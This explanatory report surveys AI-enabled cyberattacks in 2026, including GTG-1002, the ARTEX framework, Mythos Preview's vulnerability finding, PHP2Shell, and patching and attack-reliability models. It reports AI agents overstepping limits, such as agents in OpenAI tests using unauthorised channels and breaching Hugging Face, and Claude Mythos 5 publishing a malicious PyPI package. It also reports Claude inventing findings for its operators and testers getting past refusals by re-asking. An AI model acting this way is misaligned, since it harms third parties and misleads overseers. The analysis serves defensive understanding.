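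The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

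If every four hours of machine work takes ten minutes of human attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. The real number would be lower because the operators had to check every result. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Checking may therefore have become the new limit on how many intrusions one person could supervise.

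Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone else to verify the story. The report names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic based the figure of 80 to 90% on its analysis of request volumes and patterns of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. It writes that the pace, at several operations per second, "proves" that the model was working autonomously. The pace does show that nobody was typing each request, but an ordinary script can send requests quickly too, so the pace alone doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

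Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details. Victims of espionage seldom want publicity, and a group that relies mostly on common open-source tools leaves few distinctive traces. The report could also have helped or hurt the company commercially, since it made Claude look powerful but its safeguards look weak. Even so, outsiders have to trust Anthropic about who was responsible and how much of the work the AI did.

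If the account is right, it is good evidence of throughput uplift but weak evidence of capability uplift. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks like this, but the campaign doesn't show what a novice could do, because somebody in the group had to be skilled enough to build the framework.

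### The ARTEX attacks

Attackers can download a framework instead of building one. In July 2026 a GitHub user called Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free framework for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets somebody attack its network to find the weak points. ARTEX is a scaffold with no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The user defines the target, and agents plan the attack, carry it out and write a report. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX in October because attackers were using it, but other people already had copies. By late November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Government agencies call ARTEX and similar tools agentic offensive frameworks.

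The FBI issued a notice about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That is quick, but the intruder at the British Library began moving across its network within three minutes of the first trace of the intrusion, and nobody has suggested that AI was involved.

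iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives numbers for several campaigns. A China-aligned group called Storm-0940, which came in through the backup service of the software company ConnectWise, tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that it had compromised, or about 7%. Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In a separate case, an attacker used it together with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

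These cases are easier to believe than GTG-1002 because the evidence comes from several companies and police forces, not just the model's developer. The attackers reached many targets and failed against most of them, but even a low success rate produces many victims if attempts take little effort. Nobody knows how many of the same organisations Storm-0940 or Vapor Panda would have broken into without ARTEX, so the numbers show what attackers did with AI, not how much it helped them.

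The authorities agree that attackers are working faster and on a larger scale. CISA said in its 30 November alert that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the flaws they target. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents but did not give a figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC found attackers were mostly exploiting easy weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and misconfigured systems.

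The FBI goes further than CISA and says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. Both statements can be true, since a familiar technique can still be new to the person using it. The published cases give the FBI's claim less support. The ARTEX users Microsoft lists are Chinese and North Korean state groups, several of them already well known for their intrusions. The seven South Koreans might be an example of capability uplift, but only if they could not have carried out the attacks without ARTEX, and their arrest doesn't show whether they could have.

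Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind also warned that researchers were neglecting the help AI could give with avoiding detection. The frameworks have not yet borne out this concern either. ARTEX tends to set off alerts, and its users rely on finishing before anyone responds. This makes the speed of defence more important, as it is when fixing newly discovered flaws before attackers use them.

The FBI has responded with Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* describes the campaign's advice for defenders, such as deciding in advance who may cut off an intruder's access in an emergency.

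### An attack on a British ministry

The evidence is weaker for an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. The department detected an incident on 26 November 2026 and took a range of services offline. Two days later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). It had no evidence that anyone had obtained personal details and kept making payments as normal.

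The cyberattack on the British government is well established, but AI's part in it is so far only the government's judgement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". The same day, his office said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools. Speed is weak evidence, because conventional attack tools are fast too. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not describe what the AI had done, or whether it had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against mistaking the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

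### Are there more attacks?

The NCSC's figures up to August 2026 don't show the rise in total attacks that should appear if throughput uplift were already large. CNA's *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says* gives almost 2,000 reports of attacks in 2024, of which almost 90 were significant. The year to August 2026 had slightly fewer, with 1,831 reports and 80 nationally significant attacks, though the agency may not have used the same categories in both periods.

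This is only weak evidence against uplift. The figures cover attacks reported to the NCSC, so they may not include attempts that victims blocked or never noticed. They also end just before September 2026, when the NCSC began to see what it calls a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The next annual count will be a much better test.

Estimates of losses also suggest that AI's role was small until recently. The FBI linked about 4% of American cybercrime losses in 2025 to AI ($893 million of roughly $21 billion), according to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network*. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

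The losses also include fraud, which requires no intrusion. In the lawsuit, Google alleges that a Chinese network used Gemini to target hundreds of thousands of Americans. The network sent 2.5 million messages to Android users in two weeks, with links to 9,000 fake websites. That would be throughput uplift in fraud, but it is weak evidence on whether AI helps people break into computer networks.

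### How far behind are open-weight models?

When Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, it could ban the group's accounts. Nobody can do that to a person running an open-weight model on their own computer. The user can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. So the risk from a capable closed model depends partly on how soon an open one matches it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months. In earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same controls.

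AISI tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

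AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the frontier even then. Open models may therefore be further behind on whole attacks than on separate skills, although AISI has fewer ranges than tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence.

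DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The models differed more in price. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At these advertised prices, an attacker with $1,000 could run about 80 such tasks on the closed model, Opus 4.5, or nearly 3,600 on the open one, though the real cost of running an open model varies.

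The estimate has several limits. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the comparison has the least evidence about the most dangerous skills. The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The finding that the gap has narrowed depends on the internal tests from 2025, which outsiders can't examine in the same detail.

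A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. AISI matched the open models to closed ones released by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever recorded. If the same lag applied to them, open models would have caught up between August and November, but AISI warned that its results could not predict this. Closed models have since improved further. In December, Infosecurity Magazine reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

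Attackers may not need to wait for open models to catch up. In 2025 the NCSC judged it almost certain that most threat groups outside the most capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The FBI examined attackers' copies of ARTEX and found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable enough and would carry out any task described as penetration testing. Trying leaked passwords on thousands of neglected systems doesn't require a frontier model. The four-to-seven-month lag in open models matters more for attacks that only a frontier model can manage, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

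## Flaws exploited faster than they are fixed

An attacker without a leaked password often needs a flaw in the software. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the most significant AI development in cyber would "highly likely" come from vulnerability research and exploit development, which means finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. System owners were already racing to fix each publicly known flaw before attackers used it. The NCSC expected AI to make attackers faster and a large proportion of systems to fall behind.

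### The life of a flaw

A programmer's mistake may sit in software for decades before anyone notices it. A well-meaning researcher who finds it tells the software's maintainers privately, and everyone involved keeps it secret while the maintainers write a fix. By convention, the researcher publishes the details 90 days after finding the flaw or, if the fix is ready sooner, about 45 days after its release, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Once the fix is out, everyone who runs the software has to install it, which some do the same day and others never do.

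AI can help an attacker both before a flaw is reported and after it is fixed. A model can search code for unreported flaws, and an attacker who finds one first has a zero-day. A published fix shows roughly where the flaw was, but the attacker still has to understand the flaw and build an exploit that works on other people's machines. A model that speeds up this work lets the attacker use the n-day while more systems are still unpatched.

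The NCSC was more confident about n-days. It thought AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting these known flaws and so increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. For zero-days, it expected the benefit to go to skilled groups that could fine-tune a model or build their own, but less than a year later a general-purpose model was finding thousands of them.

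### What a faster exploit is worth

Suppose that a flaw affects a million servers and that every 30 days owners fix half of those still unpatched. After t days, the share still exposed is

exposed share = 0.5^(t/30)

If an attacker has a working exploit 15 days after a fix is released, 71% of servers, or about 707,000, are still exposed. After two days, 95% are still exposed, or about 955,000, which gives the attacker 35% more targets. After 60 days, only 25% are, so going from two months to two weeks helps an attacker far more than going from two weeks to two days. An attacker who already takes only two days has little left to gain except by attacking before the fix exists, when every server is exposed.

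Owners can change the result by working faster too. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the government takes to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He didn't say what kind of average he meant. If it is the time in which owners fix half of the remaining systems, the formula gives these results:

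| Time to fix half of what remains | Exposed after 2 days | Exposed after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 97% | 81% |
| 30 days | 95% | 71% |
| 8 days | 84% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 2% | 0% |

Cutting the time to fix a flaw from 50 days to eight helps a lot against an attacker who needs two weeks to exploit it. If the attacker needs only two days, most systems are still unpatched when the exploit arrives, though they are exposed for less time than before. This is why Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations in December 2026 to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

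The formula counts exposed systems, and attackers won't succeed against all of them. It also assumes that owners patch at a steady rate, which they don't.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In the few weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

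Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but through Project Glasswing it gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find flaws in that software before attackers had an equally good model. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were of high or critical severity.

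Anthropic's search of open-source software is better evidence, because outsiders checked part of it. Its model Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. If the unchecked flaws are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would deserve that rating, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which to check first.

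A real flaw still has to be turned into an exploit, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these flaws Mythos Preview could exploit. It gives one example in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

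Maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic found them. By Anthropic's estimate, it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

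The 14% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Most of the flaws were still early in their 90-day period, serious ones took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers issue fixes without announcing them. Companies repairing their own code were quicker. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Even so, Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on software security.

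### The PHP flaws

Five months later, on 21 October 2026, the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. The Google-owned security company Wiz estimates that PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites, so many website owners had to install the fixes urgently at the same time.

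PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a satisfactory fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). When PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, it can leave half-finished data behind and later treat that data as complete. The developers didn't see this as an immediate danger and disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

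At the Foundation's request, the security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July with OpenAI's tools and money. By 11 August, one of its researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find an exploitable flaw. Wiz found both flaws independently some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* reports that Wiz said one researcher had done in a week what would have taken "a world-class team months of work".

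Wiz was describing its own work, and nobody ran the comparison. Daniel Card, a security consultant, also says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human at Calif decided where to search, building on a similar bug from 2004. So AI's clearest contribution was turning a known weakness into a working attack.

If nobody could have exploited the weakness without AI, the audit may have created a new danger. The best counterargument is that Wiz reached the same result separately within weeks. An attacker with a similar model and enough skill could probably have done the same, and would not have told the PHP developers.

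The fix took two months because it required major changes to the core of PHP. In that time, companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to block attacks, and OpenAI briefed governments. LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* reports that OpenAI told the NCSC the week before the release. The developers had planned to publish the fix on 22 October. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*, Calif accidentally published a video of a working exploit on 20 October. The developers then brought the release forward by a day.

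The NCSC and the US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix at once or take their systems offline. In Britain, 32 government services went offline and four more were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution. Anews' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026) adds that the NCSC sent 50,000 notifications to businesses and other organisations. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its security advice.

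### How quickly attackers used them

In 2025 the NCSC wrote that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had "shrunk to days", but gave no figures. By October 2026, experts quoted in the Hindustan Times said attackers could find and exploit flaws in hours instead of weeks or months. The experts were giving an opinion, but several companies recorded what happened with PHP.

Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers, recorded the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Amazon couldn't establish how the attacker had learned about the flaws. On 21 October, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, its chief executive said in LBC's *Websites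 around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw*.

The first confirmed successful attack came on 24 October, against a honeypot in an especially vulnerable configuration, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Two days later CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave US federal agencies three days to act. Attempts began four days before disclosure and the first verified success came three days after it, so statistics on the time from disclosure to exploitation mean little unless they state which of the two they use.

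OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The attempts on 17 October are consistent with that, since Calif had found one of the flaws more than two months earlier. But they suggest that information leaked before defenders were ready.

About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In the best-documented case, the security company Dream found 25 compromised firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three appeared to belong to US government networks.

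The number was small because the exploit was hard to use outside a laboratory. An attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is difficult to find out remotely without crashing the program. In one operation examined by the security company Kaspersky, the attackers had found about 19,000 devices and selected only 240 to attack. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said that many of the exploits in circulation were "clearly AI-generated by people without the subject matter expertise to make them work".

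AI helped experts write a difficult exploit, but the exploits it helped amateurs write failed. In the first weeks, the precautions disrupted far more websites than any known attack did. This is evidence against the simplest version of the threat, in which anyone with a model can turn a published fix into a mass attack within hours. But more break-ins may still come to light. An attacker could also have read passwords from a server's memory without taking over the server, and those passwords would still work after the owner installed the fix.

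### How quickly owners fixed them

IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that Censys, a security company that scans the internet, had seen 42.3 million vulnerable PHP services by 26 October. Owners had fixed 9.9 million of them, or 23%, in just under five days. At the example's rate of half fixed every 30 days, they would have fixed about 11% in that time, so they started faster than in the example.

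Owners patched about 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, but only 346,000 in the 24 hours before the count on 26 October. That was about 1% of the services still unpatched, and at that rate, patching half of the rest would take roughly nine weeks. More than half of the services were still unpatched on 19 November, four weeks after the release, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). It is therefore reasonable to guess that the number of unpatched services halves in the first 30 days, but the next halving will probably take longer.

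These counts are approximate because Censys relies on the version number each service reports, and 57% of services hide theirs. Some suppliers also fix the flaw without changing the version number, so Censys counts the repaired service as vulnerable.

### Attack first, defence later?

Defenders have good reasons for optimism in the long run, because they own the code and can search it for flaws as often as they like and repair what they find. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from NCSC NZ, recommends searching code before release, when developers can fix flaws without users having to install a patch. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far more secure eventually, but it warns of a dangerous period first, while people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly.

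Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make a more general argument, that growing investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later. An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Defenders fix everything they find. Attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed, and the chance of this is

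chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

The last column of the table shows what happens if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attackers get in if defenders fix all they find | Attackers get in if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

When attackers and defenders are both poor at finding flaws, attackers seldom find any. As both improve, attackers find more flaws that defenders have missed. Once both are very good, defenders miss so few that attackers have almost nothing left to exploit. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the danger therefore rises at first and falls later.

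In this model, better searching starts to favour defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find, and the benefit comes late unless they fix nearly all of them. If they fix only half, better searching helps attackers however good it gets. The number of flaws owners have fixed is therefore a better guide to which way the balance is moving than the number an AI model has found.

A head start also helps defenders. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each flaw and attackers have only 10%, the attackers get in about 10% of the time, compared with 61% if both sides have a 90% chance. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing and OpenAI's idea of a "defender's window", the period when defenders have the best models and attackers don't.

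Defenders may not have enough time to fix flaws before open-weight models reach the current frontier. AISI estimated that these models trail by four to seven months. If maintainers take the full 90 days to publish a fix, and owners then need another 30 days to install it on half of their systems, the other half are still exposed after four months. Defenders can shorten both stages, though, and attackers don't always have a use for the flaw.

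### The British government searches its own code

A British trial shows what defenders can do in good conditions. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which organises cyber defence across departments, held weekly hackathons where teams used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws, with help from AISI and the NCSC. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* explains that the organisers wanted evidence from real systems because a model that does well in artificial tests may still do little to help secure working software.

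The results, published in June 2026, listed 407 findings. These included ways to get past a login, expose data or run an attacker's code on a government server. Some were zero-days, while the departments already knew about others and had protections in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that the departments fixed every critical or high-risk weakness they judged exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had exploited one. The models could also follow a flaw from one service into another, which the organisers said traditional scanners can't do.

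A later pilot, Project Dromos, found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that the departments fixed all the critical ones and that the government is spending another £24 million to extend the work. In June, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government teams were using models to find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

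These results are good for defenders, particularly on repairs, because the government came close to fixing everything that mattered. But it was searching its own code with frontier models and specialists, and it could tell its own staff to make the repairs. AISI also used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, and found that the methods needing more human work gave the most useful results. Few small companies or volunteer projects can spare people for this work.

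### Systems that never get the fix

Even when a fix is free, many owners can't easily install it. Of the roughly 43 million PHP services that revealed their version, about 24 million ran version 8.1 or older. PHP's developers no longer publish ready-made updates for these versions. For three of the versions, the developers released the fix only as source code, which owners have to build into a working program themselves. Some other suppliers sell or give away ready-made fixes. Only about 8.8 million vulnerable services could move straight to an official fixed version.

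Upgrading may also mean revising a website written for PHP 7 so that it runs properly, because PHP 8.0, released in 2020, changed parts of the language. Other copies of PHP are inside firewalls and storage devices, whose owners may not know they have it. The forensics expert Hal Pomeranz said in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that there are "so many embedded installations out there that will never be patched."

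Owners who installed the fix then had to install more. On 26 October PHP's developers issued another update because of a dangerous flaw in a separate compression library. On 19 November they released a third, which fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities in the newest version, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. The number of flaws found in all software in 2026 is on course to be about double the previous year's record, so other programs are likely to need repeated updates too. Each update takes time to test, and an organisation that skips the test risks breaking its own services.

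The NCSC predicted in 2025 that a "digital divide" would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't, because it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. The PHP figures show a divide with a more ordinary cause, as owners who had kept their software current were also the quickest to fix it. Within five days, owners had fixed nearly 75% of the services on the newest version, PHP 8.5, but just under half of those on the oldest two versions that still receive official updates.

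Better access to AI would help with only part of this. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security tools for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. That could help a small hospital find flaws in its software and perhaps write some of the fixes. But it wouldn't replace outdated computers, such as the 30,000 Windows 7 workstations that Ireland's health service was still using in 2021.

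The NCSC advises taking equipment offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor it properly. A council can take a website offline for a day, but a water company may depend on an old machine to run its pumps. The NCSC was particularly concerned about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, because some of it has weaker security and its failure could interrupt essential services.

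OpenAI has proposed telling organisations that protect many others about serious flaws early, so that they can prepare defences before the public announcement. It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a vulnerability to repair systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that the company imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that would either warn the owner of a vulnerable site or patch the system automatically. Automatic patching might reach some of the forgotten machines, but nobody would have tested the patches on them, and a faulty patch could shut down many of them at once.

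## AI agents that carry out whole intrusions

The third threat model is an AI agent that carries out a whole intrusion once a person gives it a high-level goal, such as taking over a company's research network. The agent finds a route, carries out each step and handles any problems without further help. An exploit usually gets an attacker into one computer, and most of the work of an intrusion comes after that. In GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the technical work, people still chose the targets and approved the important steps.

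OpenAI includes the ability to carry out whole intrusions in its definition of Critical, its top danger level for cyber. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal".

An agent that can carry out a whole intrusion might also attack something nobody asked it to attack, as happened several times during tests in 2026. Cyber capability is therefore relevant to loss of control as well as to misuse.

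### What would limit the number of attacks

Labour limits most attackers today. The hypothetical ransomware gang in the earlier example had time for 20 attacks a year, at 100 hours each. If an agent did everything except the ten hours of ransom negotiation, the gang could carry out 200 attacks a year. If the agent also negotiated, the gang's working hours would hardly limit the number of attacks. The remaining limits would be the cost of computing, the supply of victims whose systems the agent could break into, and the defenders.

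The computing for an intrusion by an AI agent may not cost much. In Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $168,000 would pay for a thousand runs, which could all happen at the same time. Real attacks would probably cost more, because the simulated network was small and had no human defenders.

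Until now, a gang needed either many people or a flaw shared by all the victims to attack a thousand organisations in one night. With AI agents it might need neither, and that many victims at once could overwhelm the specialists who help them recover.

### Reliability over 32 steps

The earlier twenty-step example showed how much a small gain in reliability matters on a long task. The same calculation works for the 32 steps of The Last Ones, another of AISI's simulated networks. If every step has to succeed and each has the same chance of success, then

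chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^32

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes the whole attack about 19% of the time. One that succeeds at 99% completes it about 72% of the time, nearly four times as often. A small test of a single step could easily miss the difference between the two agents, because in a hundred attempts the weaker one would fail about five times and the stronger one about once.

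Real agents can notice that a step has failed and try again. The last column of the table is for an agent that can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success.

| Success per attempt | Finishes without retries | Finishes with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

In this example, an agent that fails 10% of the time but can retry does as well as one that fails only 1% of the time and can't retry. Better error recovery could therefore make long attacks succeed even if a model's individual skills barely improved.

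Retries help less in practice, because an agent that failed for lack of a skill will probably fail again. The steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps each have a 99% chance of success and one has a 20% chance, the agent finishes about 15% of the time without retries, and getting better at that one step would help most.

Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, has a benchmark of complete attacks that includes how well models recover from failed steps, though retrying doesn't help with a step a model cannot do at all. Irregular also gives models goals to achieve on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did much better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

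### When a person orders the attack

When a criminal or spy gives an agent a goal, the agent replaces people they would otherwise have to hire. ARTEX, an attack framework that its author withdrew in October, already works roughly this way, though its users mostly broke in through weaknesses that were easy to exploit. Some attacks on poorly protected systems therefore fit this threat model. For well-protected systems, the public evidence comes almost entirely from tests.

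In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI on the obstacles between a test result and a real attack. The attacker would have to deal with the model's safeguards and the developer's monitoring, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outpace any security team. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC likewise warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

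The usual ways to stop an attack of this kind target the person behind it. The developer can close the user's account or train the model to refuse the request, and the police may arrest the user. These measures don't help if nobody ordered the attack.

### When nobody ordered it

OpenAI treats attacks by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to severe cyber harm. Unauthorised actions are a problem of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people have given it. The damage a badly aligned model could do to other people's networks depends largely on its hacking skill, so measuring cyber capability helps to show how bad a failure of alignment could be, though not how likely it is.

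A company can reduce misuse by not releasing a model to the public, but this does much less to prevent unauthorised actions, because the company's staff still train and test the model. OpenAI therefore applies the second pathway to internal development as well as release.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through channels they weren't authorised to use, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI found that the main cause was an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers helped check the findings.

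OpenAI concluded that the agents' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks, and called the incident a warning that agents can take dangerous actions no human has directed. It paused some of its training for two weeks. It later tested the production safeguards on its released models and believes they would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

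On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

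All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise set up a fictional scenario in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access, by mistake.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who install it. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

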